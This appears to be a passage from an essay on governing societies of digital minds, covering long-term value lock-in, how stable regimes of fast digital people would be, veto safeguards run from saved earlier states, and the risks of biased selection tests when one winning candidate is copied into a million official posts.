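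A regime that survived its first years might last a very long time. In a 2022 paper on lock-in, Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed values and run institutions that pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human regimes change partly because founders die and their successors reinterpret what they wanted. A government that had saved a copy of its founder could run it and ask her what she wanted. This mechanism underlies Karnofsky's worry that somebody might fix a society's rules in its software too early.

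Too little stability would also be dangerous. As Caplan suggested in his objection about human property, fast digital people could go through many upheavals in one human lifetime. At 1,000 times human speed, one revolution per century of their own time would mean about 800 revolutions in 80 human years. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security requires extremely stable peace and economic protection. But they also advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially any that would remove people's desire to reverse them.

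One proposed safeguard lets a person's earlier saved state observe the effects of a change to her mind and approve or veto it. This could rescue someone whose employer had trained her to enjoy her own mistreatment. Applying it to a whole government would give people from the past a veto over everyone who came later. An expiry date on each veto would keep some of the protection without making the founders' opinions permanent.

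### Who writes the test

Whoever writes a selection test can shape a population without using force. Suppose a ministry examines 100 candidates for an administrative job, half of whom support the government, and copies the top scorer into a million posts. If political views are unrelated to ability, the winner is equally likely to come from either side. Now suppose one question raises government supporters' scores by half a standard deviation. A supporter will then win almost four times in five, and when one does, all million officials will share her views. If the ministry used the same exam to hire a million humans, the question would increase the share of supporters, but many opponents would still be hired.

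Even if the exam is fair, copying a single winner a million times produces officials who agree with one another. A government that wants its officials to hold a range of views therefore has to copy several winners and decide openly which differences to keep.

Publishing the whole test would help critics find biased questions, but it would also help candidates game the test. An independent body could keep part of the test secret and have people from rival parties check that part. Bostrom and Shulman's arrangement for treaties might work here, with the opposition writing the test of political neutrality and the government's experts looking for hidden flaws. The examiners should not belong to a candidate's lineage. Hanson expects favouritism within lineages to be a bigger problem than family favouritism is today, and thinks it could make the judgment of professional experts less reliable.

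Auditors would also need access to the losing candidates. If the ministry deleted the other 99, nobody could later find out whether the exam had rejected the most able or just the most critical. If their states were saved and the candidates consented, auditors could give all 100 a different exam and compare the rankings. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing enough information to reconstruct the most advanced AI systems, mainly for the systems' own sake, and suggest that spending about 0.1 percent of a system's running budget on this might be reasonable. Every stored candidate would be a target for thieves, so the auditors would need better security than most employers have.

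Somebody also has to approve the next test. Hanson expects his world to select for personalities that are good at governing others of the same personality. If a million copies of one official decide how to choose their successors, they will probably favour a test that someone like them would do best on. A legislature could require that people outside the lineage, both human and digital, approve the test, and set a date by which every template must compete again against candidates who have never held office.
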